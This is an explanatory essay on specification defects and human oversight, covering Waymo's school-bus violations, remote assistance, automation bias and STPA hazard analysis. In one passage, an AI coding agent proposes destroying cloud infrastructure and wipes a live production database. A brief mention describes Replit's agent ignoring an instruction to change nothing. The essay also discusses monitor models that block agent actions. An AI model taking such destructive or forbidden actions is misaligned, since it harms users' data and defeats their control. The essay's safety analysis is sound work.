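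Other changes have taken longer. In 2024 the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group recommended the change. That year it also required companies that design and build aircraft to adopt formal safety management systems, but existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to fully implement them.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing in 2026. It renewed Boeing's authorisation in May 2025 for three years, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design but do not establish that the design is safe.

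### How automated vehicles reach the road in 2026

Car manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, whereas the 737 MAX needed a regulator's approval. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well an automated driving system drives. A company needs an exemption only if its vehicle departs from one of them, for instance by lacking some of the controls a human driver would use. A driverless car can therefore be on the road without the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) having reviewed its driving rules. The agency can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, such as Waymo's.

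States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and requirements vary widely. Arizona had no review process in 2018, when Uber was testing there. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies need further permission to carry paying passengers. Applicants describe the *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions in which the car is supposed to drive itself, and certify that the car meets the state's requirements. In 2026, Texas introduced an authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles that relies largely on companies' own statements.

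The European Union uses *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to submit a description of the driving system, an analysis of its hazards and evidence that it is safe. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. National law governs where these vehicles may drive.

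| System | Approval before use | What the authority sees of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| US federal self-certification | None for driving behaviour | Usually nothing, unless it investigates or the company needs an exemption |
| California permits | A permit for each stage | The operational design domain, test information and the company's certifications |
| EU type approval | Approval of the design | A system description, hazard analysis and safety evidence |

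Of these systems, only the European one routinely gives an authority a hazard analysis before the vehicle goes on sale. The authority could then notice an assumption like Boeing's four seconds, provided the manufacturer had written it down. Manufacturers must also report changes to the information they submitted, so that the authority can decide whether the design needs further assessment. That safeguard would fail if a manufacturer changed the software without updating the documents, as Boeing did.

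## What human supervisors can correct in operation

Not every case can be settled when a system is approved, so designers leave some decisions to a person who fills gaps in the specification as they come up in operation. For example, a driverless car would need a very long list of rules to interpret every gesture by a police officer, but a person looking at the camera image can usually tell what a gesture means.

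To correct a system in operation, a supervisor needs time to act before harm occurs, a view of the relevant facts, a question whose answer determines what the system should do, and the authority to make the system follow that answer. Uber's operator in Tempe could have braked at any moment but wasn't watching the road. Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over.

### Advice from a distance

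*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects their answers. The remote staff generally can't steer, accelerate or brake, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

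Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the role of its human agents in *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer questions from the driving software, which can use or reject each answer. They don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If every car sent one question an hour, an agent would have 84 seconds for each.

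Messages between a Waymo car and a remote agent typically take 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in an American centre and 250 if the agent is abroad. This is fast enough to help a stationary car but not to handle a sudden emergency, because the agent also needs a second or more to react. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, too suddenly for a remote agent to help. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

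A stopped school bus should be much easier for a supervisor to handle, because the car can wait. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the signals are off.

### The rule that sent cars past school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what followed. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing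 or its stop arm was out.

The software ranked keeping out of a bus's way above waiting for children. Each rule makes sense alone, but ranking them in this order was a specification defect. It did no visible damage until a change elsewhere in the software brought the two rules into conflict.

The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car passed a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company corrected the software on every affected car. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which required no further repairs. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no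 collisions.

Austin's school district had already told NHTSA that five more incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo gave that assurance in a letter of 5 November, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The letter told the district that the updates "were in place", which was premature because installation began that day and took nearly two weeks. Cars still running the old software may therefore have caused some of the five incidents.

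The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off hours until it had made deeper changes. Waymo refused, saying its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The district had the best view of the problem, through cameras on its buses, but had no authority over the cars.

### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The incident involving a remote agent happened after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video.

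At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier between the two directions. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

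Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and nobody was hurt.

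The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB has established that the agent gave a wrong answer, but it has not determined the probable cause. Shepardson writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, which is possible, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman estimates that a final report could take one to two years from the start of the investigation.

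### The recall query

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. NHTSA will also assess what caused these later incidents.

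Austin's early figures alone don't account for that majority. The district had counted 19 violations when Waymo announced the recall, including five after the letter of 5 November, so at most 10 of its first 24 came after that date. The rest of NHTSA's later incidents must have happened after mid-January, in other places, or without the district recording them. NHTSA keeps its total confidential.

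Waymo responded that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). That is encouraging if true, but part of the period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run. Citations also undercount incidents. For example, the first event in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to a citation.

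Detecting violations depends heavily on cameras. Koopman thinks most of the reports come from Austin because the buses there carry automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing the violation. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that the cars committed no violations there or that nobody recorded any.

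The comparison with human drivers is also disputed. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations, but they also drive most of the cars. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times the human rate, the opposite of what Waymo told the public. Neither Koopman nor Waymo has published enough data to settle the dispute.

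A query doesn't establish that the correction failed, because the later incidents may have had other causes. The one on East Oltorf Street apparently did. The car stopped and stayed stopped until an agent gave it a wrong answer. A software change that ranks waiting for school buses above clearing the road doesn't help if the software is working from the incorrect information that there is no active school bus.

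### The answer, the question and the rule

The public record doesn't explain why the agent gave a plainly wrong answer. The NTSB has not described what the agent could see. The image may have been poor, or it may have shown the warning lights between flashes. The agent may also have seen four cars drive past and inferred that the signals were off. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether the connection was slow, but neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents whom Waymo allows to hold only a foreign licence work overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

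The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" made a mistake easier because it combined two facts, so "No" could mean that either was false. It also didn't indicate what the car would do after the answer. An agent who answered "Yes" to "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus now?" would be taking responsibility for the manoeuvre rather than just describing a picture. A better version might ask about the bus and the stop arm separately and let the agent answer "I can't tell", which would keep the car where it is. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether the agent had that option.

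The strongest criticism applies to the rule that let the car proceed after one answer. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system can reject suggestions. The system did not reject the answer it received on East Oltorf Street, although the school bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

A Waymo car asks for help because its software has low confidence, so the agent's answer should affect what the car does. How much weight the answer should get depends on what the car has already detected. Suppose the camera data indicate a 90% chance that the signals are on, and agents are right 99% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong,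 or about 8%.

At those odds, driving on makes sense only if passing an active school bus is less than 11 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. It is surely much worse than that, so the car should stay stopped and ask again. If the camera images had made it only 50% likely that the bus was active, just 1% of the "No" answers would be wrong, and the case for moving would be much stronger. Nobody outside Waymo knows how confident the software was that morning.

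If no answer could ever release the car, a bus that broke down with its arm extended would leave the car blocking the lane until someone came to move it. A workable compromise would be to let one "Yes" hold the car, but to require confirmation from another source for a "No" that contradicts a detected stop arm.

### Ten wrong releases in a thousand

Even with 99% accuracy, agents answering quick questions about a video feed will wrongly let cars proceed in about 10 of every 1,000 cases where a bus's signals are on. Doubling the fleet doubles the number of mistakes unless the software sends questions less often or the agents' answers become more accurate.

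As with the inspection teams, a second check helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the first. If N is the number of buses with active signals and e is the first agent's error rate, then

wrong releases = N × e × P(second check is wrong, given that the first was)

The middle row below assumes that half of the first agent's mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anybody.

| Second check | Chance that it repeats the first mistake | Wrong releases per 1,000 |
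|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Another agent who sees the same pictures | About 50% | About 5 |
| A 99% accurate check with unrelated errors | 1% | 0.1 |

The second agent in the middle row may be just as careful as the first and still do fifty times worse than we would expect if their errors were independent. School bus location data could provide a check whose errors are largely unrelated to the agent's. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online school bus trackers to keep its cars away from the buses, or temporarily put safety drivers in the cars, but as far as he knows it did neither.

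Confirmation also causes delays. If the car moves only when both checks return "No", and each wrongly returns "Yes" for 1% of buses with inactive signals, needless waits roughly double, from 10 to 20 in every 1,000 such buses. This is a minor drawback when the car is already stationary.

### Vigilance and automation bias

A person's error rate changes with the job, although it is fixed in the example. One reason is automation complacency, as in Tempe. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook contrary information, even when it is correct.

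Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students on a simulated flight task. Some of the students had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to read the instruments themselves. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the instruments were accurate.

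Professionals show this bias too. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Teams of two were no better than people working alone at noticing problems the automation had missed, which gives little support for treating a second crew member as an independent check. Training reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but in the same line of research it didn't reduce the number of failures they overlooked. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

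Waymo's agents avoid part of this problem because they respond only when a car sends a question, so they don't have to watch uneventful traffic for hours. But they can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars drove past school buses because their software ranked two rules wrongly, and nothing in the recall report suggests that the cars sent a question first.

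Automation bias doesn't explain the answer on East Oltorf Street very well either. The car had stopped, which suggested a school bus with active signals, but the agent contradicted that. If anything, the designers had the opposite bias and had given a human answer too much weight.

The tendency to miss rare targets may be more relevant to people who answer questions all day. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for an object in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. If most of the cars' questions about school buses concern parked buses with their signals off, agents might come to expect "No" and miss more of the active ones. With a 30% miss rate, the 10 wrong releases would become 300. The 30% rate comes from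 a laboratory task and isn't an estimate for Waymo, which hasn't published its agents' error rate or the mix of questions they get.

### AI agents that ask permission

A coding agent can show the user a *permission prompt* and wait for approval before it deletes a file or runs a command. The user has the authority to refuse and usually has plenty of time, but may not understand what the command would do.

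*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove this, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. It also doesn't show how often users approve dangerous requests, which is the rate that matters. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 70 that users refuse could include all of them or none. The visual search results give some reason for pessimism, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and dangerous requests are rare.

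As users gain experience, many stop approving each action beforehand and instead step in when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This way of supervising works well for mistakes that users can undo.

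Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review the actions and block the risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Still, the model doesn't get tired, and Anthropic knows roughly how often it fails, while the users' failure rate is unknown.

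In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), the software instructor Alexey Grigorev describes in detail how he approved a disastrous action. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud service, which shared infrastructure with an existing site for online courses. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of them in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and hadn't copied the state file, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates.

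Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, the agent obtained the old state file, which described the live course site. It then proposed having Terraform destroy everything listed in the file, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the live site, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

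The agent hadn't broken an explicit rule, unlike Replit's agent, which ignored an instruction to change nothing. The instructions were incomplete because nobody had told Grigorev's agent that the state file covered a live site or that the site had to be preserved. Grigorev had the time and the authority to prevent the loss, but the agent's proposal was about which method was tidier. A list of what the command would delete, with the course database at the top, would have given him a much better chance of refusing.

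Grigorev now reviews Terraform's plans himself and runs any destructive command by hand. He also turned on deletion protection for the database. Until someone turns that setting off, Amazon's service rejects any command to delete the database, even one that a tired user has just approved.

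## Finding missing requirements before approval

Grigorev turned on deletion protection only after losing the database. Several methods help engineers find such requirements before a system goes into use. They start from the harm the system could do or the situations it could face.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as control problems. A person or program gives a command that is wrong for the situation, or fails to give one that is needed, which can happen even when every part is working. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps.

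The analysts first name the *losses* that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence, so for a nuclear power station the release of radioactive material counts as a hazard but the wind doesn't. Inverting a hazard gives a general requirement, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

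Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. It includes people as well as software. Every controller works from a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls, which can be wrong. The software on the Mars Polar Lander probably cut the engines because its process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. Drawing the diagram alone can expose a fault, such as a controller that never receives the information it needs.

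In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. Withholding a command could be unsafe, and so could giving it at all, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or letting it last too long or end too soon. Finally, they trace how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule or had a false process model. They also look for correct commands that have no effect, such as braking on a flooded runway.

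### A worked table for "resume driving"

Suppose a driverless car has stopped near another stopped vehicle. Its planning software can send a "resume driving" command, which stays in force until the car has passed. The losses to avoid are an injury or death, and an emergency crew arriving too late. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: the car moves close to people who are boarding a vehicle, leaving it or crossing the road to it
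- H2: the car moves with a person underneath it or touching it
- H3: the car blocks an emergency vehicle

| How the command is unsafe | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The other vehicle has broken down, the way round it is clear, and an ambulance is waiting behind the car | H3 |
| Given | The other vehicle is a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out | H1 |
| Given | The car has just hit something, and a person may be underneath | H2 |
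| Given too early | The bus has folded in its stop arm, but a child is still crossing | H1 |
| Lasts too long | The bus's signals were off when the software gave the command, but they come on before the car reaches the bus | H1 |
| Ends too soon | The car stops halfway round the broken-down vehicle and blocks the other lane too | H3 |

Inverting a row gives a requirement for the software. Three of the rows give these:

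1. The software must not give the command while a school bus's signals are active.
2. After a collision, the software must not give the command until someone or something has confirmed that nobody is under the car or touching it.
3. The software must withdraw the command if a school bus's signals come on before the car reaches the bus.

Leveson and Thomas say the situation in each row must describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller takes it to be. The first requirement therefore applies even when the software has misread the signals, and the analysts have to ask how that could happen. Waymo's cars broke this requirement first because of how their software ranked its rules, and later because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Analysts also can't cross out a row just because there is a safeguard, such as a remote agent who checks, since STPA assumes that safeguards may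 fail.

Rows can conflict. If an ambulance is waiting behind the car while a school bus is loading, it is hazardous to give the command and hazardous to withhold it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, shows how a program can detect such conflicts. Let G be the set of situations in which giving a command is hazardous, and W the set in which withholding it is. A safe rule exists only if no situation belongs to both:

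G ∩ W = ∅

The program combines every value of every relevant variable to list the possible situations. For the car, the variables might be the bus's signals (on, off or unclear), a person underneath (yes, no or unclear) and a waiting emergency vehicle (yes or no), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. Engineers then mark the hazardous ones. The program can't resolve a conflict, but it can help them decide deliberately which hazard is worse. Sometimes they can redesign the system to remove the conflict. In Thomas's example of a moving train with an emergency on board, opening the doors is dangerous, and so is keeping passengers in unless they can walk through to the next carriage.

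Anyone who fills in the car's table today already knows about the Austin and San Francisco cases, so the completed table isn't evidence that STPA would have predicted either one.

### Completeness criteria

Around 1990, Matthew Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues proposed criteria for the form of a specification. For every state the software can be in, the requirements should cover every input that could arrive, including an impossible value, a signal at an unexpected moment, and no signal. They should also specify what the software assumes about the world after a restart and how old a reading can be before the software stops using it.

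Some of these criteria are simple logic. If the software chooses between actions on conditions c₁ to cₙ, then at least one condition must always be true, and no two may be true together:

c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ is always true

cᵢ and cⱼ are never both true, for i ≠ j

The delivery robot's rules are incomplete because they cover red and green signals but not a dark one. A program can find that gap without any information about streets, provided someone has listed "dark" as a possible state. Waymo's two rules about buses conflicted, since a bus could be loading children and need a clear path at the same time.

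Lutz later built on these criteria in a checklist for spacecraft software, aimed at the faults that had proved dangerous on Voyager and Galileo. It focuses on the interfaces between components and on how the software handles unexpected inputs. A reviewer might ask what the software does if an expected message never arrives, or arrives twice.

Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, reviewed incidents at an aircraft engine maker and concluded that more thorough completeness checks could have caught many of the problems. In one incident, an engine's two control computer channels powered up at different times during a start. They commanded maximum fuel flow, and a brief fireball came out of the back of the engine. The fuel valve then failed to close when the pilot shut the engine down. The software had already passed extensive verification and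 ground tests, but the pilots had operated it in a way the designers hadn't foreseen. Atherton found about seven requirements errors in that part of the design, but only two were new, and other factors had hidden the rest. The conclusion about completeness checks is a judgement made in hindsight, in a thesis that Leveson supervised.

A rule can meet the completeness criteria and still be a bad rule. Boeing's 2.5-degree limit for MCAS, for example, was a definite number that covered every case. In the inspection experiments, reviewers who used checklists also did worse than those who followed procedures telling them how to search.

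### A register of domain assumptions

Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots in memos, separate from its requirements. Atherton found that the engine maker also kept its assumptions separate from its requirements. An *assumption register* lists each domain assumption with a way to check whether it is still true. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording how and when to check each assumption, and what to do if it is false. The entries below are invented but based on cases from earlier sections.

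| Assumption | How to check | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote agents misread fewer than 1 in 1,000 active school buses | Mix recorded stops with known answers into their questions | Every month | Require a second confirmation before the car moves |
| Pilots correct a runaway stabiliser within four seconds | Time ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with other warnings sounding | Before approval, and after any change to how far the software can move the stabiliser | Rate the hazard again |
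| No more than two delivery robots use the kerb ramp | Count the robots | Before adding another | Rewrite the waiting rule |

Writing down the check shows how much testing it would require. If the agents misread no buses in n recorded stops, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 recorded stops without a mistake, or roughly 43 for each of the 70 agents on duty.

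Some assumptions need checking only after a particular event, which Leveson and Thomas call a *signpost*. The decision to let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far should have been one. Other assumptions gradually stop being true without any such event. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although both carried a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Its designers had assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow the system if it conflicted with an air traffic controller, and that two controllers would be on duty. The control centre had been using only one at night for some time. One airline's training had also differed from what the designers assumed for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking it.

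*A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2014) contrasts this approach with earlier attempts to find general warning signs, such as a maintenance backlog, that would apply across a whole industry. An assumption specific to one system can give a more precise warning, but only if somebody has recorded it. Leveson and Thomas also suggest having people outside the project do the checking, because they are under less pressure to explain away bad news.

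### Harm without a malfunction

Uber's system reported no failures in Tempe. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a car that works as designed and still hits someone. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It addresses the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate but not broken, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The inadequacy may be in the specification or in performance, such as a camera that can't pick out a dark coat at night.

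The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazardous scenario, developers look for the conditions that trigger the harm. They can then improve the function or restrict where and when the car uses it, and test the result.

The standard also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving on real roads or varying the conditions in a simulator, and evidence that the remaining risk meets a target set beforehand. As with the remote agents, a million kilometres without encountering a new hazardous scenario would still be compatible with a true rate of three per million kilometres.

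Testers can also estimate the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind they haven't seen. If they record 10,000 unusual events, and 50 of them are of a kind that occurred only once, the standard Good-Turing estimate of that chance is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. But this works only if the test drives resemble later use and the car and its software stay the same. Distance driven before Waymo's August 2025 update would have been little help in predicting how the new software would respond to school buses.

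### Invariants on robots

Some requirements are precise enough for a computer to check continuously. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as a speed limit. The car's second requirement can become the invariant that its speed stays at zero after a collision until a confirmation arrives. Software can check this because it has access to both the car's speed and whether the confirmation has arrived. On Cruise's vehicles, it couldn't have checked "nobody is under the car" because the collision system couldn't see there.

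Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, used invariants to test nine robotic systems, including a drone, a warehouse robot and an unmanned ground vehicle. They replayed recordings of normal runs, corrupted values in the messages between components, and watched for software crashes and broken invariants. According to their table, 38 of the 75 bugs appeared only as broken invariants, so a test that looked for crashes would have missed about half. (Their text gives slightly different counts for two of the systems.)

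Only the makers of the ground vehicle had supplied a concrete safety specification. On that system, 22 of 27 bugs (81%) needed an invariant check to detect, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) on the other eight systems, where the testers had to work out invariants from manuals and normal behaviour. The systems differ in other ways, but the fuller specification probably gave the testers more to check against.

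Even a speed limit is easy to get wrong. Several systems accepted negative speeds, perhaps because their software checked only that the number was below the limit. The drone kept its speed in each of two directions within the limit, but not its actual speed, which is

v = √(vₓ² + vᵧ²)

If a speed limit of 5 metres per second is checked separately in two perpendicular directions, a drone moving at 4 in each passes both checks while flying at 5.7. On another robot, testers found and reported that the arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers didn't fix the problem, and the arm later damaged itself beyond repair in use.

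The same checks can run in the finished product and stop the machine when a condition fails. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider this monitoring essential for components that learn, because developers can specify only part of what those components should do. A monitor still depends on its own sensors and limits, and one that is too strict will cause false alarms like those that led Uber to suppress braking.

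### Comparisons with older methods

STPA competes with two mid-20th-century methods. *Fault tree analysis* starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For instance, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve sticks *and* the heating fails to switch off. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers start from each part and work out how it could fail and what would follow. Both methods are good at finding broken parts, and engineers who know the failure rates can use a fault tree to calculate the event's probability. But a part that meets a bad requirement hasn't failed, so these methods can easily miss specification defects. Thomas cites a fault tree for an aircraft collision warning system that omitted the case where the warning appears but the controller doesn't notice it.

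Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) also calls the approach more effective, cheaper and easier to use.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared safety analysis methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system.

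| Method | Software safety requirements found | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most but took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it is cheaper, at least for beginners. Per minute of work, it found only about 10% more than FMEA. The groups had a two-hour limit, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

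The percentages in the second column add up to 100%, so they are probably each method's share of one combined list. They don't measure how many of the necessary requirements each method found, and a method that produces longer lists would score higher whether or not the extra entries mattered. The comparison is based on nine group reports. The university group that ran it included a student who was developing software for STPA.

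Other comparisons are mixed. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman applied the method to a car's forward collision avoidance system and found 14 inadequate commands or events with effort judged to be moderate. When Sulaman and colleagues compared that analysis with an FMEA of the same system, the two gave similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, the kind of assessment that Boeing failed to reopen for MCAS.

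### Skill, stopping and advocacy

The results depend on the analysts. Thomas (2024) tells newcomers that, as with most such techniques, they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers beginners who get stuck a more formal way to construct the causes, which should also make gaps easier to spot. A formal structure can prompt an analyst to ask about false information, but the analyst still has to know that a school bus's lights go dark between flashes.

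It is also unclear when an analyst should stop looking for causes. Thomas criticises fault trees for having no stopping rule, since an analyst can almost always break a cause down further, but STPA's fourth step has no stopping rule either. The handbook's list of reasons why an aircraft's brakes might not detect a landing ends with "Etc." Leveson and Thomas reply that the four ways for a command to be unsafe are provably complete. That is a reasonable answer for the columns of a table, but not for its rows. A program can generate every combination of the listed variables, but none will include "a child is still crossing" if nobody has listed it.

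Much of the favourable evidence for STPA comes from people who developed or teach it. Inventors usually run the first trials of a new method, and this doesn't make their results wrong. The independent results support the more modest claim that STPA is at least a useful addition to the older methods and tends to direct attention to software and people. A team that can use only one method would have to weigh this against the fact that STPA doesn't produce probabilities.

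### AI models and agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works properly.

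The analysis starts from what people value. The user wants privacy and the colleagues want prompt notice, so the losses are a leak and a late message. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from these and then make them precise enough to enforce:

- An email must leave out any data that is private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each person attending.

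A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user only about the uncertain ones. This could avoid some of the routine approvals that make people stop reading permission prompts.

One cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention would forbid any email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. If the agent has to list the events to find a clash, that policy conflicts with the duty to notify people, and Thomas's test would reveal the conflict.

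Doshi and colleagues checked the approach in a mathematical model by searching all sequences of actions up to a set length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the email can reveal it without breaking any rule, so label accuracy belongs in the assumption register.

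Others apply STPA to the companies and safeguards around a model. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) finds that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to existing checks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match the abilities of the model in use. If the model becomes too capable for them, the developer must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do. This requirement is sensible, but enforcing it depends on how well the developer can measure those abilities. *E-LENS* (2025) also counts unfair treatment and damage to a reputation as losses.

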